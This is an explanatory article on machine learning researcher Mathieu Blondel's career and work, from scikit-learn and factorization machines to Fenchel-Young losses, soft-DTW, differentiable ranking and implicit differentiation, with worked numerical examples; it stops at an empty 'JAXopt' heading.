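# Mathieu Blondel: from a Kobe University PhD to optimization and language model research at Google DeepMind

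## Career path and early work: Kobe University, scikit-learn and NTT

Mathieu Blondel is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind in Paris. Blondel completed a PhD in machine learning at Kobe University in Japan in 2013, worked at the Communication Science Laboratories of the telecommunications company NTT in Kyoto until 2019, and then joined Google in Paris. Much of Blondel's research concerns how to train models that contain a discrete choice or an optimization problem. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 40 publications under Blondel's name, including two from the NTT years that later sections explain, on soft-DTW (2017) and Fenchel-Young losses (2019). Since 2024, Blondel has also published papers on aligning language models.

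An older biography by Blondel, on Google's research site, lists the employer as "Google Research, Brain team", while a later one lists Google DeepMind for the whole period since 2019. Both refer to the same job. Google merged the Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023, and the later biography uses the new name for the earlier years too. Google DeepMind remains Blondel's stated affiliation, and the laboratory supported *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search*, a June 2026 paper that Blondel co-wrote.

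### How a model learns

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a model that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds computes a score for each class from the pixels, say 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which here gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

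Suppose the photograph shows a dog. The loss function measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class, which is 1.41 here and would be zero if the model were certain of "dog". The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each number changes. For this loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the right class, which gives 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A step of size one in the opposite direction moves the scores to 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, raising the probability of "dog" to 0.55 and lowering the loss to 0.60. In practice, the training program carries the gradient back through the formula to the parameters, a procedure called backpropagation, and repeats small steps over many examples.

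Argmax, the operation that picks the highest-scoring option, breaks this procedure. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it returns "cat". If the dog's score rises from 1 to 1.1, or even to 1.9, it still returns "cat", so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. The answer changes only where the two scores tie, and it jumps there, so the gradient does not exist. Blondel and co-authors pointed out in 2020 that the derivatives of ranking are also zero or undefined.

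### scikit-learn

During the PhD, Blondel was one of the main contributors to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning methods for the programming language Python. Blondel is seventh of 16 authors on the paper that introduced it, *Scikit-learn* (Pedregosa, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2011). The team wanted to bring machine learning to people outside the field, such as biologists and physicists, through a general-purpose language, and they wanted the library to be fast. On a dataset of 4,400 examples with 500 features (input numbers) each, their version of the elastic net, a linear model with a mixed penalty, took 0.52 seconds, compared with 1.44 and 73.7 seconds for two other Python toolkits. Two competitors were faster at k-means, a method for grouping similar examples.

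The library's interface set it apart. A second paper, *API design for machine learning software* (Buitinck, Louppe and colleagues, 2013), with Blondel as third of 15 authors, describes a small set of commands that every method in the library shares. A user first creates an object, called an "estimator", and gives it only settings, such as the strength of a penalty. The command `fit` then runs the learning algorithm on the training data and stores the result on the same object. After that, `predict` gives answers for new examples. To replace logistic regression with a random forest, a different kind of model, the user changes only one name in the code.

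Objects that prepare data follow the same pattern, with `transform` in place of `predict`. Calling `fit` on a scaler with heights of 160, 170 and 180 cm stores their mean, 170, and their standard deviation, about 8.2. Calling `transform` then turns a new height of 190 into about 2.4. Because the scaler reuses the stored numbers, it prepares training and test data in the same way, which is easy to get wrong by hand.

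The shared commands also let users build large procedures out of small ones. A pipeline chains several preparation steps to a final model and has its own `fit` and `predict`. A grid search tries many settings of any estimator, including a pipeline, and keeps the combination that does best on held-out data. Programmers can also use objects from outside the library, as long as they have the right commands. Buitinck and colleagues acknowledged that the standard way to save a fitted model could break between versions and could run malicious code when someone loaded a file from an untrusted source.

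The individual share of each author is hard to read off a joint paper. scikit-learn's *Older Versions*, the project's archive of release notes, is more helpful, with Blondel's name beside more than a dozen entries from March 2011 to September 2012. Some of the main ones:

| Release | Blondel's contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (March 2011) | `RidgeCV`, efficient leave-one-out version | Chooses the penalty strength of a linear model by holding out each example in turn |
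| 0.8 (May 2011) | Kernel principal component analysis | Condenses many features into a few, allowing for curved relationships |
| 0.9 (September 2011) | Loader for the svmlight format, with Lars Buitinck | Reads a common file format for data that is mostly zeros |
| 0.10 (January 2012) | k-means for sparse data | Groups examples without storing all the zeros |
| 0.11 (May 2012) | `partial_fit` for stochastic gradient descent | Trains a model on one batch of data at a time |
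| 0.12 (September 2012) | `LabelEncoder` | Converts text labels into numbers |

The `partial_fit` command allowed learning from data that arrives in pieces, which the 2011 paper had left for future work. Scikit-learn's author lists credit Blondel with four commits (recorded changes to the code) in release 0.5, published in October 2010, 120 in release 0.9 and 114 in release 0.11. Blondel later contributed at a lower rate, and scikit-learn credits Blondel with a `predict` command for two clustering methods in release 0.15.

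By the time of the interface paper in 2013, the project had 183 contributors and its documentation drew 37,000 visitors a month. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020), a review of the field's software, called scikit-learn the industry standard for classical machine learning on small and medium-sized datasets, and attributed this largely to its consistent interface. The 2013 design excluded structured prediction, where the answer is a whole object such as a sequence or a ranking, because it would need different data formats and commands. Blondel later did much of his work on loss functions in that area.

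### Removing a feature for every class at once

*Block Coordinate Descent Algorithms for Large-Scale Sparse Multiclass Classification* (Blondel, Seki and Uehara, 2013), the main journal paper of Blondel's PhD period, is about training models that leave out most of their input features. A document classifier may have hundreds of thousands of features, one per word, and a separate weight for each word in each class. The paper's training method removes useless words from the classifier completely.

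The method uses a regularization penalty, a term added to the loss. An older penalty adds up the absolute values of all the weights and pushes many of them to zero individually. A word's weight can then be zero for "sport" and "politics" but not for "finance", so the model still has to look the word up. Blondel, Seki and Uehara instead treat the weights of one word across all classes as a single block and penalize the block's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A word with weights 3, 4 and 0 has a block length of 5. This penalty tends to either set a block to zero in every class or keep it as a whole.

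Training updates one block of weights at a time and holds the others fixed. Each update moves the block in the direction that lowers the loss, then shortens it by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.6, a block of 3, 4 and 0 shrinks from length 5 to 4.4 and becomes 2.64, 3.52 and 0. A block of 0.3, 0.4 and 0 has a length of only 0.5, so the whole block becomes zero and the word is removed from the model. The resulting models were compact and trained faster than logistic regression with the same penalty, while reaching comparable test accuracy. Blondel released the code in a package named lightning, which follows scikit-learn's `fit` and `predict` conventions.

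### Factorization machines at NTT

In Kyoto, Blondel turned from single features to combinations of features, which matter when, for example, several genes together produce a trait that none of them produces alone. His slides *Convex Factorization Machines* (Blondel, 2015) start with the classical solution, polynomial regression, which gives each pair of features its own weight, or 49,995,000 weights for 10,000 features. Worse, a pair that never occurs in the training data gets a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing about it.

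Movielens 1M, a standard dataset for film recommendation, has 6,040 users, 3,900 films and about a million ratings. The ratings cover roughly 4 percent of the more than 23 million possible user-film pairs, and the purpose of a recommendation system is to predict the rest.

Factorization machines, which Steffen Rendle proposed in 2010, give each feature a short vector (a list of numbers) and compute the weight of a pair from the two vectors. The prediction is

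ŷ = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

where xⱼ is the value of feature j, wⱼ its individual weight, w₀ a constant and ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. If a user has the vector (1, 2) and a film has (0.5, 1), their pair weight is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, even if this user never rated this film. The user's other ratings shaped the first vector and other people's ratings of the film shaped the second. With 10,000 features and vectors of length 10, the model has 100,000 numbers to learn for its pairs in place of 49,995,000.

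Prediction also takes little compute, because the model does not have to process each pair separately. If three features contribute 1, 2 and 3, the pair products are 2, 3 and 6, which sum to 11. The same result comes from squaring the sum of the contributions to get 36, subtracting the sum of their squares, which is 14, and halving the difference.

The original method requires the user to choose the length of the vectors, and depending on the random starting point, training may end in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Convex Factorization Machines* (2015), by Blondel, Fujino and Ueda, removed both drawbacks with a convex formulation, in which any solution better than its neighbours is also the best overall. The method learns the full table of pair weights under a penalty on its eigenvalues, numbers that indicate how many independent patterns the table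 contains. The penalty drives most eigenvalues to zero, so a few vectors are enough to describe the table, and the data and the penalty strength determine how many. The algorithm never stores the table itself. It starts with no vectors, repeatedly adds the vector expected to improve the current solution most, and readjusts the weights of those it already has.

The table compares the best-performing convex version with the original on four recommendation tasks. Errors are root mean squared errors on test data, so lower is better. Times include the search for good settings.

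| Dataset | Convex: error | Original: error | Convex: time | Original: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens 100K | 0.93 | 0.93 | 6.7 min | 10.1 min |
| Movielens 1M | 0.85 | 0.86 | 39 min | 3.9 h |
| Movielens 10M | 0.82 | 0.81 | 4.3 h | 5.8 h |
| Last.fm | 2.05 | 2.13 | 6.9 min | 14.2 min |

The two are about equally accurate, except on Last.fm. The convex version mainly saves time, because it has one fewer setting to search. It is guaranteed to find the best overall solution only if the algorithm runs to convergence, and in these experiments Blondel and colleagues stopped early to keep the number of vectors under 50. The convex version had a clearer advantage on artificial data, because the original model can only represent tables without negative eigenvalues. When the true table had some, the original model's error was 139.66, compared with 21.17 for the convex version, but the errors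 were almost equal (5.97 and 5.93) when it had none.

The next problem was combinations of three or more features. Rendle had defined such higher-order models but gave no algorithm to train them, and computing every combination directly is impractical because 10,000 features form about 167 billion triples. One way to avoid this uses an identity from *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (Blondel, Ishihata and colleagues, 2016), which covers both factorization machines and a related model that also multiplies features by themselves. The identity splits the sum over all combinations into those that contain a given feature and those that do not.

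In *Higher-Order Factorization Machines*, Blondel, Fujino and colleagues (2016) turned the identity into a table that a computer fills in row by row. If the example above gains a fourth feature with contribution 4, the triples without it contribute 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The triples with it contribute 4 times the sum of pairs among the first three features, which is 4 × 11 = 44. The total is 50, computed without listing the triples. For triples of 10,000 features, the table takes about 30,000 steps for each entry of the vectors. Working backwards through it gives the whole gradient in a number of steps of the same order. Soft-DTW, a year later, also computes gradients through a table of this kind.

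Blondel and colleagues knew of no earlier use of a higher-order model on a real problem, so they tested one on four link-prediction tasks. The score is the probability that the model ranks a true link above a false one. Moving from pairs of features to triples raised it from 0.856 to 0.875 for co-authorship between researchers, from 0.880 to 0.888 for enzymes and from 0.778 to 0.786 for films. For links between genes and diseases it stayed at 0.717. Combinations of four or five features brought no further improvement on any task. They also built a smaller variant that uses one set of vectors for combinations of every size. With triples it matched the full model on three of the four tasks, but with five features its score on films fell to 0.621.

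The last paper of the series, from 2017, covers models with several outputs. *Science of Machine Learning*, a page on NTT's research, describes how the tasks share a small set of vectors, so that the model finds combinations useful across tasks. It suggests medical diagnosis and plant breeding as uses. *Surrogate Modeling via Factorization Machine and Ising Model* (2025) describes the higher-order models as more expressive than the pairwise version but says they require considerably more computation.

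## How discrete choices are made differentiable: Fenchel-Young losses, soft-DTW, sorting and ranking

Most of Blondel's methods for discrete choices start by rewriting the choice as an optimization problem. For argmax over three classes, the classes can be written as the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The inner product of the scores with one of these vectors is the score of that class, so argmax returns the vector with the largest inner product. The search can also include mixtures such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), because a mixture never scores higher than the best class in it.

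The answer still jumps when two scores cross. To prevent this, Blondel and co-authors subtract a regularizer, a penalty that is lower for mixtures than for pure options:

prediction = the μ that maximizes ⟨θ, μ⟩ − Ω(μ)

Here θ is the list of scores, μ is a candidate answer and Ω is the regularizer. With a suitable Ω, the answer moves gradually as the scores change, so it has a useful gradient. The options can also be alignments of two series, rankings or subsets of items.

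### Fenchel-Young losses

A model with a new prediction function needs a loss function to match. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, gave a recipe that produces one from any regularizer, extending their earlier treatment of classification in *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2018). The loss is

L(θ; y) = Ω*(θ) + Ω(y) − ⟨θ, y⟩

where y is the right answer and Ω*(θ) is the largest value that ⟨θ, μ⟩ − Ω(μ) can reach. Since y is one of the candidates in that maximization, Ω*(θ) is at least ⟨θ, y⟩ − Ω(y), and the loss can't be negative. This is the Fenchel-Young inequality, which gives the losses their name. If Ω is strictly convex (curved like a bowl, with no flat stretches), the loss is zero only when the prediction equals the right answer.

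Suppose the scores are 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, and the first class is correct. Two regularizers give these results:

| Regularizer Ω(μ) | Prediction | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, Σ μⱼ log μⱼ | softmax: (0.54, 0.36, 0.10) | 0.62 | (−0.46, 0.36, 0.10) |
| Half the squared length, ½ Σ μⱼ² | sparsemax: (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.09 | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) |

The first row is the ordinary logistic loss. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold, here 0.5, is set so that the resulting values sum to one. The sparsemax loss is Ω*(θ) + Ω(y) − ⟨θ, y⟩ = 0.79 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.09. The two losses are on different scales, so the smaller number doesn't mean a better prediction.

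As in the photograph example, the gradient is the prediction minus the right answer, here (1, 0, 0). This holds for every Fenchel-Young loss with a strictly convex regularizer, so the training program never has to differentiate through the maximization. The loss is also convex in the scores, whereas the more obvious choice, the squared distance between the prediction and the right answer, is not always convex in them.

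Sparsemax can give a class a probability of exactly zero. If that class is the right one, the negative logarithm is infinite, but the matching Fenchel-Young loss stays finite. This loss is zero once the right class scores at least 1 higher than every other class. For example, sparsemax turns scores of 2, 0.8 and −0.5 into (1, 0, 0). If the first class is right, the loss is zero and this example no longer changes the model, whereas the logistic loss would keep increasing the gap between the scores.

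The recipe covers many losses that other researchers had invented separately, including the squared loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines and the loss of conditional random fields, a model for labelling sequences. *Learning with Fitzpatrick Losses* (2024), by Rakotomandimby, Chancelier, de Lara and Blondel, constructed a second family, which the recipe doesn't produce, with the same prediction functions but lower loss values. Other researchers still use the original framework, for example to compare losses related to softmax in *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?* (2026).

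Multiplying the regularizer by a strength t changes the prediction in the same way as dividing the scores by t. In the softmax example, a strength of 0.1 gives (0.98, 0.02, 0.00), which is close to argmax and barely responds to small changes in the scores. A strength of 10 gives (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), which responds smoothly but hardly distinguishes the classes. Every method below has this trade-off between bias and a usable gradient.

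### Soft-DTW: comparing series that run at different speeds

Two recordings of the same word may differ in length and speed. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares time series like these by matching their points in order, and may match one point to several. The DTW value is the smallest possible total cost of the matched pairs, where the cost of a pair is usually the squared difference between its points. The series (1, 3) and (1, 1, 3) have a DTW value of zero, because the 1 in the first series can match both 1s in the second.

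Two series of ten points have 1,462,563 possible alignments, but a computer can find the best one with a table of only 100 cells. Each cell holds the cost of the best alignment up to point i of one series and point j of the other:

r(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{ r(i−1, j−1), r(i−1, j), r(i, j−1) }

where d(i, j) is the cost of matching the two points. The last cell holds the DTW value. The work is quadratic, so doubling the length of both series quadruples it.

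DTW makes a poor loss function because its gradient jumps whenever a different alignment becomes the best. *Soft-DTW* (Cuturi and Blondel, 2017) replaces the minimum in each cell with a smoothed one, −γ log Σ exp(−a/γ), where a ranges over the three values being compared and γ sets the strength of the smoothing. For values of 1, 2 and 4 and γ = 1, the smoothed minimum is 0.65. The last cell then depends on every alignment, most heavily on those with the smallest total distance, and computing time is still quadratic in the length of the series.

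The gradient with respect to the matching costs is an average alignment, which gives the probability that each pair of points is matched. Cuturi and Blondel computed it by working backwards through the stored table, as Blondel had done for higher-order factorization machines. This takes about one step per cell, while a forward recursion would take a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of cells. However, the computer has to keep the whole table in memory.

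They tested soft-DTW by averaging ten series at a time on 79 datasets from fields such as astronomy and medical imaging. The table shows the share of datasets on which soft-DTW found an average with a lower DTW loss than DBA, the established method.

| Strength γ | Random starting point | Starting from the ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 90% |

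A low strength is best by this measure. But when Cuturi and Blondel plotted averages of heartbeat recordings, computed from a random start, a strength of 0.01 produced a kink that none of the original series had, while a strength of 1 gave a curve that closely matched them. The right strength depends on what the average is for. They also trained small networks to predict the last 40 percent of a series from the first 60 percent. The networks did better on DTW when trained with soft-DTW at low strengths, and better on the ordinary squared distance when trained with that distance.

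#### The bias and its correction

Soft-DTW can be negative, and with squared differences as costs, it is never smallest when the two series are identical. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (Blondel, Mensch and Vert, 2020) described these defects.

A small example shows both problems. With a smoothing strength of 1, comparing the series (0, 1) with itself gives −0.55. Comparing it with (0.2, 0.8) gives −0.64, so under soft-DTW the series is closer to a flattened copy than to itself. Flattening lowers the total distance along the imperfect alignments, and the smoothed minimum includes those alignments too.

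The correction subtracts half of each series' soft-DTW value with itself:

D(x, y) = S(x, y) − ½ S(x, x) − ½ S(y, y)

where S is soft-DTW. Identical series now get exactly zero, and the flattened copy gets 0.07. For two other cost functions, Blondel and colleagues proved that D is never negative and is zero only for identical series. For squared differences they proved only that the gradient vanishes at identical series, and they conjectured from numerical tests that D is never negative.

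Even so, they used squared differences in their experiments on 84 datasets, and the correction helped. In nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new series the label of the closest known one, the corrected version was better than plain soft-DTW or within 1 percent of it on 87 percent of the datasets. Plain soft-DTW was better than the corrected version or within 1 percent of it on 53 percent. *Soft-MSM* (2026), which develops a differentiable loss from another way of aligning series, cites both the defects and the correction.

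Aligning proteins is a similar problem, with amino acids in place of numbers and gaps where one sequence has lost or gained a piece. In 2023, Llinares-López, Berthet, Blondel, Teboul and Vert described in *Nature Methods* a neural network that can learn the scores for such alignments from examples because the alignment step is differentiable. The network improved alignment correctness by up to two or three times on distantly related proteins, where standard tools often fail.

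### Sorting and ranking

A ranking gives each value its position in the sorted order. Ranked from largest to smallest, the values 2.9, 0.1 and 1.2 have ranks (1, 3, 2), which stay the same when a value changes slightly. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, made ranks differentiable using the permutahedron, the shape formed by all orderings of the numbers 1 to n and all weighted averages of them. For three values, it is a hexagon with the six possible rankings at its corners.

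Ordinary ranking picks the corner that pairs large values with small ranks. With half the squared length as regularizer, the answer becomes the point of the permutahedron nearest to the list of values, after a change of sign and division by the strength. With a strength of 1, the computation goes as follows:

1. Change the signs and sort from largest to smallest, which gives (−0.1, −1.2, −2.9).
2. Subtract (3, 2, 1), which gives (−3.1, −3.2, −3.9).
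3. Find the closest list that never increases from one entry to the next. This is isotonic regression. Here the list already decreases, so it stays as it is.
4. Subtract the result from the list in step 1, which gives (3, 2, 1), and restore the original order to get (1, 3, 2).

With a strength of 10, step 1 gives (−0.01, −0.12, −0.29) and step 2 gives (−3.01, −2.12, −1.29). The second list increases, so isotonic regression replaces all three entries with their mean, −2.14. The soft ranks, in the original input order, are 1.85, 2.13 and 2.02. They rank the inputs correctly but are all close to the average rank of 2.

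At strength 1 the soft ranks are exact, but their gradient is still zero. Soft ranks are exact whenever neighbouring values differ by at least the strength, and the gaps here are 1.1 and 1.7. At strength 10 the ranks respond to changes in the values, so raising the third value from 1.2 to 2.2 lowers its soft rank from 2.02 to 1.95 and raises the other two slightly.

Isotonic regression takes a number of steps proportional to n, because the algorithm merges neighbouring entries that are in the wrong order and averages them. Sorting takes about n log n steps and accounts for most of the computation. The gradient takes about n steps, since each merged block averages the incoming numbers. Earlier methods compared every value with every other or solved an optimal transport problem, which matches values to positions through repeated approximation. The training times below are for an image classifier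 with 100 classes. The last column gives the number of values at which a graphics processor ran out of memory while computing gradients.

| Method | Growth in cost | Training time | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | quadratic | 29 hours | 1,000 values |
| All pairs | quadratic | 16 hours | 2,500 values |
| Soft ranks, quadratic regularizer | n log n | 21 hours | none up to 5,000 |

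The new method was about as accurate as optimal transport, and both slightly outperformed the logistic loss. The all-pairs method did not outperform it, but was the fastest of the three ranking methods at this size. It ran entirely on the GPU, while Blondel and colleagues solved the isotonic regression in their method on the CPU. *Merge Hulls Without Copying Vertices* (2026) addresses this bottleneck with a faster GPU solver that gives nearly identical ranks and gradients. How much training time the solver saves depends on how much of each step is spent on ranking.

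Blondel and colleagues also trained models to predict complete rankings on 21 datasets. Adding soft ranks to a linear model improved its results on 15, made little difference on four and worsened them on two. At test time they used ordinary ranks, which is safe because soft ranks never reverse the order of the scores. The regularization strength needed no tuning in this experiment because the model could rescale its scores to compensate. Tuning was important in the image experiment, where the scores first had to be scaled to between 0 and 1.

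Sorting needs smoothing less than ranking does, because sorted values already change with the inputs. In a test of regression on corrupted data, with the largest errors excluded, ordinary sorting worked well on all the datasets. Other researchers have since used soft ranks inside larger models, such as *XicorAttention* (2025), a neural network for time series.

### Losses from f-divergences

Softmax and sparsemax are two points on a continuous scale. Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, a project that began with an idea of Blondel's, searched this scale and beyond it for better losses, including for language models. An f-divergence measures how far a probability distribution p is from reference weights q:

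D(p, q) = Σⱼ qⱼ f(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Each choice of f gives a regularizer, and the Fenchel-Young recipe turns it into a loss. The KL divergence, with f(u) = u log u, gives softmax and the logistic loss when all the reference weights are 1. It also appears in the alignment of language models, where it keeps a model close to its reference model.

The α-divergences give softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. For the scores 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, α = 1.5 gives the probabilities (0.64, 0.36, 0) and a loss of 0.22. Most of these predictions have no simple formula, so Roulet and colleagues search for the threshold by bisection, which halves the possible error at each step. The threshold is too low if the probabilities sum to more than one and too high if they sum to less. The extra time was negligible compared with the time taken by the rest of the network.

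They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs. They also trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The table gives the percentages of images classified and next tokens predicted correctly.

| Divergence | Images | Next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL (logistic loss) | 76.87 | 48.66 |
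| α = 1.5 | 77.56 | 48.70 |
| Chi-square (sparsemax loss) | 76.06 | 46.75 |
| Squared Hellinger | 72.81 | – |
| Jensen–Shannon | 72.24 | – |

The gain on images came without retuning the training settings, which had been standard for the logistic loss. The gain of 0.04 points in language modelling is too small to show an advantage. Nobody had tried the losses in the last two rows before, and they did clearly worse.

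The results were more favourable when the researchers started from a language model that others had trained with the logistic loss. They trained a model with 250 million parameters to summarize news articles, once on human-written summaries and once on the token probabilities of a larger model, a technique called distillation. In both cases, the chi-square and α = 1.5 losses produced summaries that overlapped more with the reference summaries than the logistic loss did. Generating text with ordinary softmax worked almost as well as using the matching prediction function, so a user can change the loss without changing the software that runs the model. Learning the reference weights from data did not improve the results.

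### Knapsack and top-k

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Top-k, which picks the k highest-scoring items, is the special case where all items weigh the same. Blondel and co-authors published a differentiable top-k method in 2023. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026), by Vivier-Ardisson, Sander, Parmentier and Blondel, handles both problems with a table like the one in DTW. For each item and each remaining weight limit, the table records the larger of the totals with and without the item.

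Smoothing that maximum has the same effect as in soft-DTW. Suppose three items have values of 5, 4 and 3 and weights of 2, 2 and 1, and the weight limit is 3. The best choice is the first and third items, worth 8, followed by the second and third, worth 7. An entropy-smoothed maximum with a strength of 1 selects the items in proportions of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.95. These proportions respond to changes in the values, so a model can learn from them, but the items can't be divided, so the final program has to return to a hard choice. With a strength of 0.1, the proportions are almost exactly 1, 0 and 1, and the gradient is nearly zero.

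## Differentiating through an optimization problem: JAXopt and the differentiable programming book

Soft ranks are the solution of an optimization problem, and Blondel and his co-authors derived a gradient rule for that specific problem. Many other programs contain a solver, an algorithm that searches for the best value of some quantity. Training such a program requires knowing how the solution changes when the solver's inputs change.

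A common case is choosing the strength of a penalty. Suppose a model has one parameter x. The training data pull it towards 3 and a penalty of strength θ pulls it towards 0, so training minimizes

f(x, θ) = (x − 3)²/2 + θx²/2

At θ = 0.5 the solution is 2 and its derivative with respect to θ is −4/3, so raising θ by 0.01 lowers the solution by about 0.013. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of settings at once if it has the derivative of the solution with respect to each one. A grid search, like the one in scikit-learn, is impractical with that many settings.

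### Two ways to compute the derivative

Unrolled differentiation treats the solver as an ordinary program and carries the gradient back through all its steps. This requires storing the results of each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. A forward version avoids this storage, but its computing time grows with the number of variables. Both versions need a solver written in software that supports automatic differentiation, which rules out many established solvers.

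Implicit differentiation ignores the steps and uses a condition that the solution satisfies. At the minimum, the slope of f in x is zero:

F(x, θ) = x − 3 + θx = 0

When θ changes a little, x has to change too, to keep F at zero. F grows by 1 + θ = 1.5 per unit of x and by x = 2 per unit of θ, so 1.5 times the derivative of x with respect to θ, plus 2, must equal zero. The derivative is therefore −4/3, regardless of how the solver found x = 2.

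Suppose the loss on held-out data is (x − 2.5)²/2, which is smallest at x = 2.5. Its gradient at x = 2 is −0.5, and multiplying by −4/3 gives a gradient of 0.67 with respect to θ. A gradient descent step with step size 0.3 lowers θ to 0.3 and moves the solution to 2.31.

The technique has a long history in numerical analysis, but researchers usually had to derive and program the formulas again for each type of problem. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, automated this work. The user writes only the condition F, as a Python function. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every elementary operation in a program, supplies the derivatives of F. With many variables, the division by 1.5 becomes a system of linear equations:

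A J = B, where A = −∂F/∂x and B = ∂F/∂θ

J contains the derivative of every entry of the solution with respect to every input, but training rarely requires all of it. Backpropagation starts from v, the gradient of the loss with respect to the solution, solves Aᵀu = v and multiplies u by B. In the example, v = −0.5 and A = −1.5, so u = 1/3, and multiplying by B = 2 gives 0.67 again. This requires solving only one linear system, however many inputs there are. The software never has to write out A, because iterative methods for linear systems use only products of A with vectors.

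If the problem has constraints, the slope at the solution may not be zero. Suppose x may not exceed 1. At θ = 0.5 the solution is 1, where the slope is −1.5. A gradient step of size one leads to 2.5, and the nearest allowed point is 1 again. The solution is therefore a fixed point of taking a gradient step and then returning to the nearest allowed point, and F can be the difference between the start and the end of this move. Blondel and colleagues provided a catalogue of such conditions, and users can combine any of them with any solver that finds the same solution.

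### Solutions that are not exact

Most solvers stop a little short of the exact solution. The table shows the results of both methods on the first example, with gradient descent starting at x = 0 and using a step size of 0.5.

| Steps | x | Unrolled derivative | Implicit derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 0.000 | −1.000 |
| 2 | 1.875 | −0.750 | −1.250 |
| 3 | 1.969 | −1.125 | −1.313 |
| 4 | 1.992 | −1.266 | −1.328 |
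| Exact | 2.000 | −1.333 | −1.333 |

After three steps, the error of the unrolled derivative is ten times that of the implicit one. Blondel and colleagues found that for gradient descent on strongly convex problems, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, the advantage grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also proved a general guarantee. Near the solution, the error of the implicit derivative is at most

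(β/α + γR/α²) × the error of the solution

where α is a lower limit on how strongly F responds to x, and R is an upper limit on how strongly it responds to θ at the solution. β and γ limit how fast the responses to θ and to x vary from point to point. In the example, α = 1.5, β = 1 and γ = 0, so an error of 0.031 in the solution after three steps means an error of at most 0.021 in the derivative, which is exactly the error in the table. The guarantee is weak when α is small. In a test on ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty), where a formula gives the exact derivative, the measured errors closely followed the limit. Unrolling did much worse at the same accuracy of the solution.

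Unrolling gives the derivative of the value the solver returned, while implicit differentiation estimates the derivative of the exact solution. If a program deliberately stops its solver early, unrolling therefore gives a more accurate derivative of what the program computes.

### Experiments

The memory savings were clearest when Blondel and colleagues tuned the penalty strength of a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on artificial data with 700 training examples and 100 to 10,000 features. On a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, unrolling ran out of memory at 2,000 or more features with one solver and at 750 or more with two others. Implicit differentiation was also faster on ordinary processors, and both methods produced classifiers with similar losses on held-out data.

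A second experiment compressed MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into ten artificial images, one per digit. The goal was for a classifier trained only on these ten images to do well on the original training set. Each adjustment of the 7,840 pixels required the gradient of a trained classifier. Making 4,000 adjustments took 1 hour 55 minutes with implicit differentiation and 8 hours 5 minutes with unrolling, and the resulting images looked the same.

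In a medical example, the researchers used gene activity to predict whether 299 breast cancer patients would survive for five years. An inner optimization problem summarized each patient's data in ten numbers, and training adjusted the summary to improve the prediction. Given one patient who survived that long and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for a summary learned separately and 72.4 percent for the better of two logistic regressions on the full data. The margins of error were two to three points, so the ten numbers did about as well as the full data, but not measurably better.

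The last experiment was to compute how the resting positions of 128 soft particles in a box change when half of the particles grow. The answers converged with implicit differentiation, but with unrolling they did not converge for many of the 40 random starting positions, because the solver makes abrupt changes as it runs.

### Where the method needs care

The linear system has a unique solution only if A is invertible, which is the matrix equivalent of a number being nonzero. If a program minimizes (x₁ + x₂ − θ)²/2, for example, any two numbers that add up to θ are a solution, so the optimality condition does not determine how much each number changes when θ changes. A common workaround is to find a J that comes as close as possible to satisfying the equations. The smallest such J assigns half of the change to each number, but the solution that a particular solver returns may change differently.

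A poor choice of F can cause the same trouble even when the solution is unique. The condition (x − θ)² = 0 has the solution x = θ, whose derivative is 1. But both derivatives of F are zero at that solution, so the formula gives 0/0. Writing the condition as x − θ = 0 fixes this.

Non-smooth problems have points, called kinks, where no derivative exists. In the example with the limit x ≤ 1, the solution stays at 1 until θ reaches 2 and then begins to fall, so the derivative is 0 just below 2 and −1/3 just above it. The Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero, has a finite number of kinks as the penalty strength varies. Blondel had already co-written papers on differentiating the Lasso, and the 2021 paper added a proof that, with probability one for data drawn from a continuous distribution, implicit differentiation is valid everywhere except at the kinks. Blondel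 and colleagues left it to future work to extend the theory to problems that do not satisfy the smoothness and invertibility conditions.

### JAXopt

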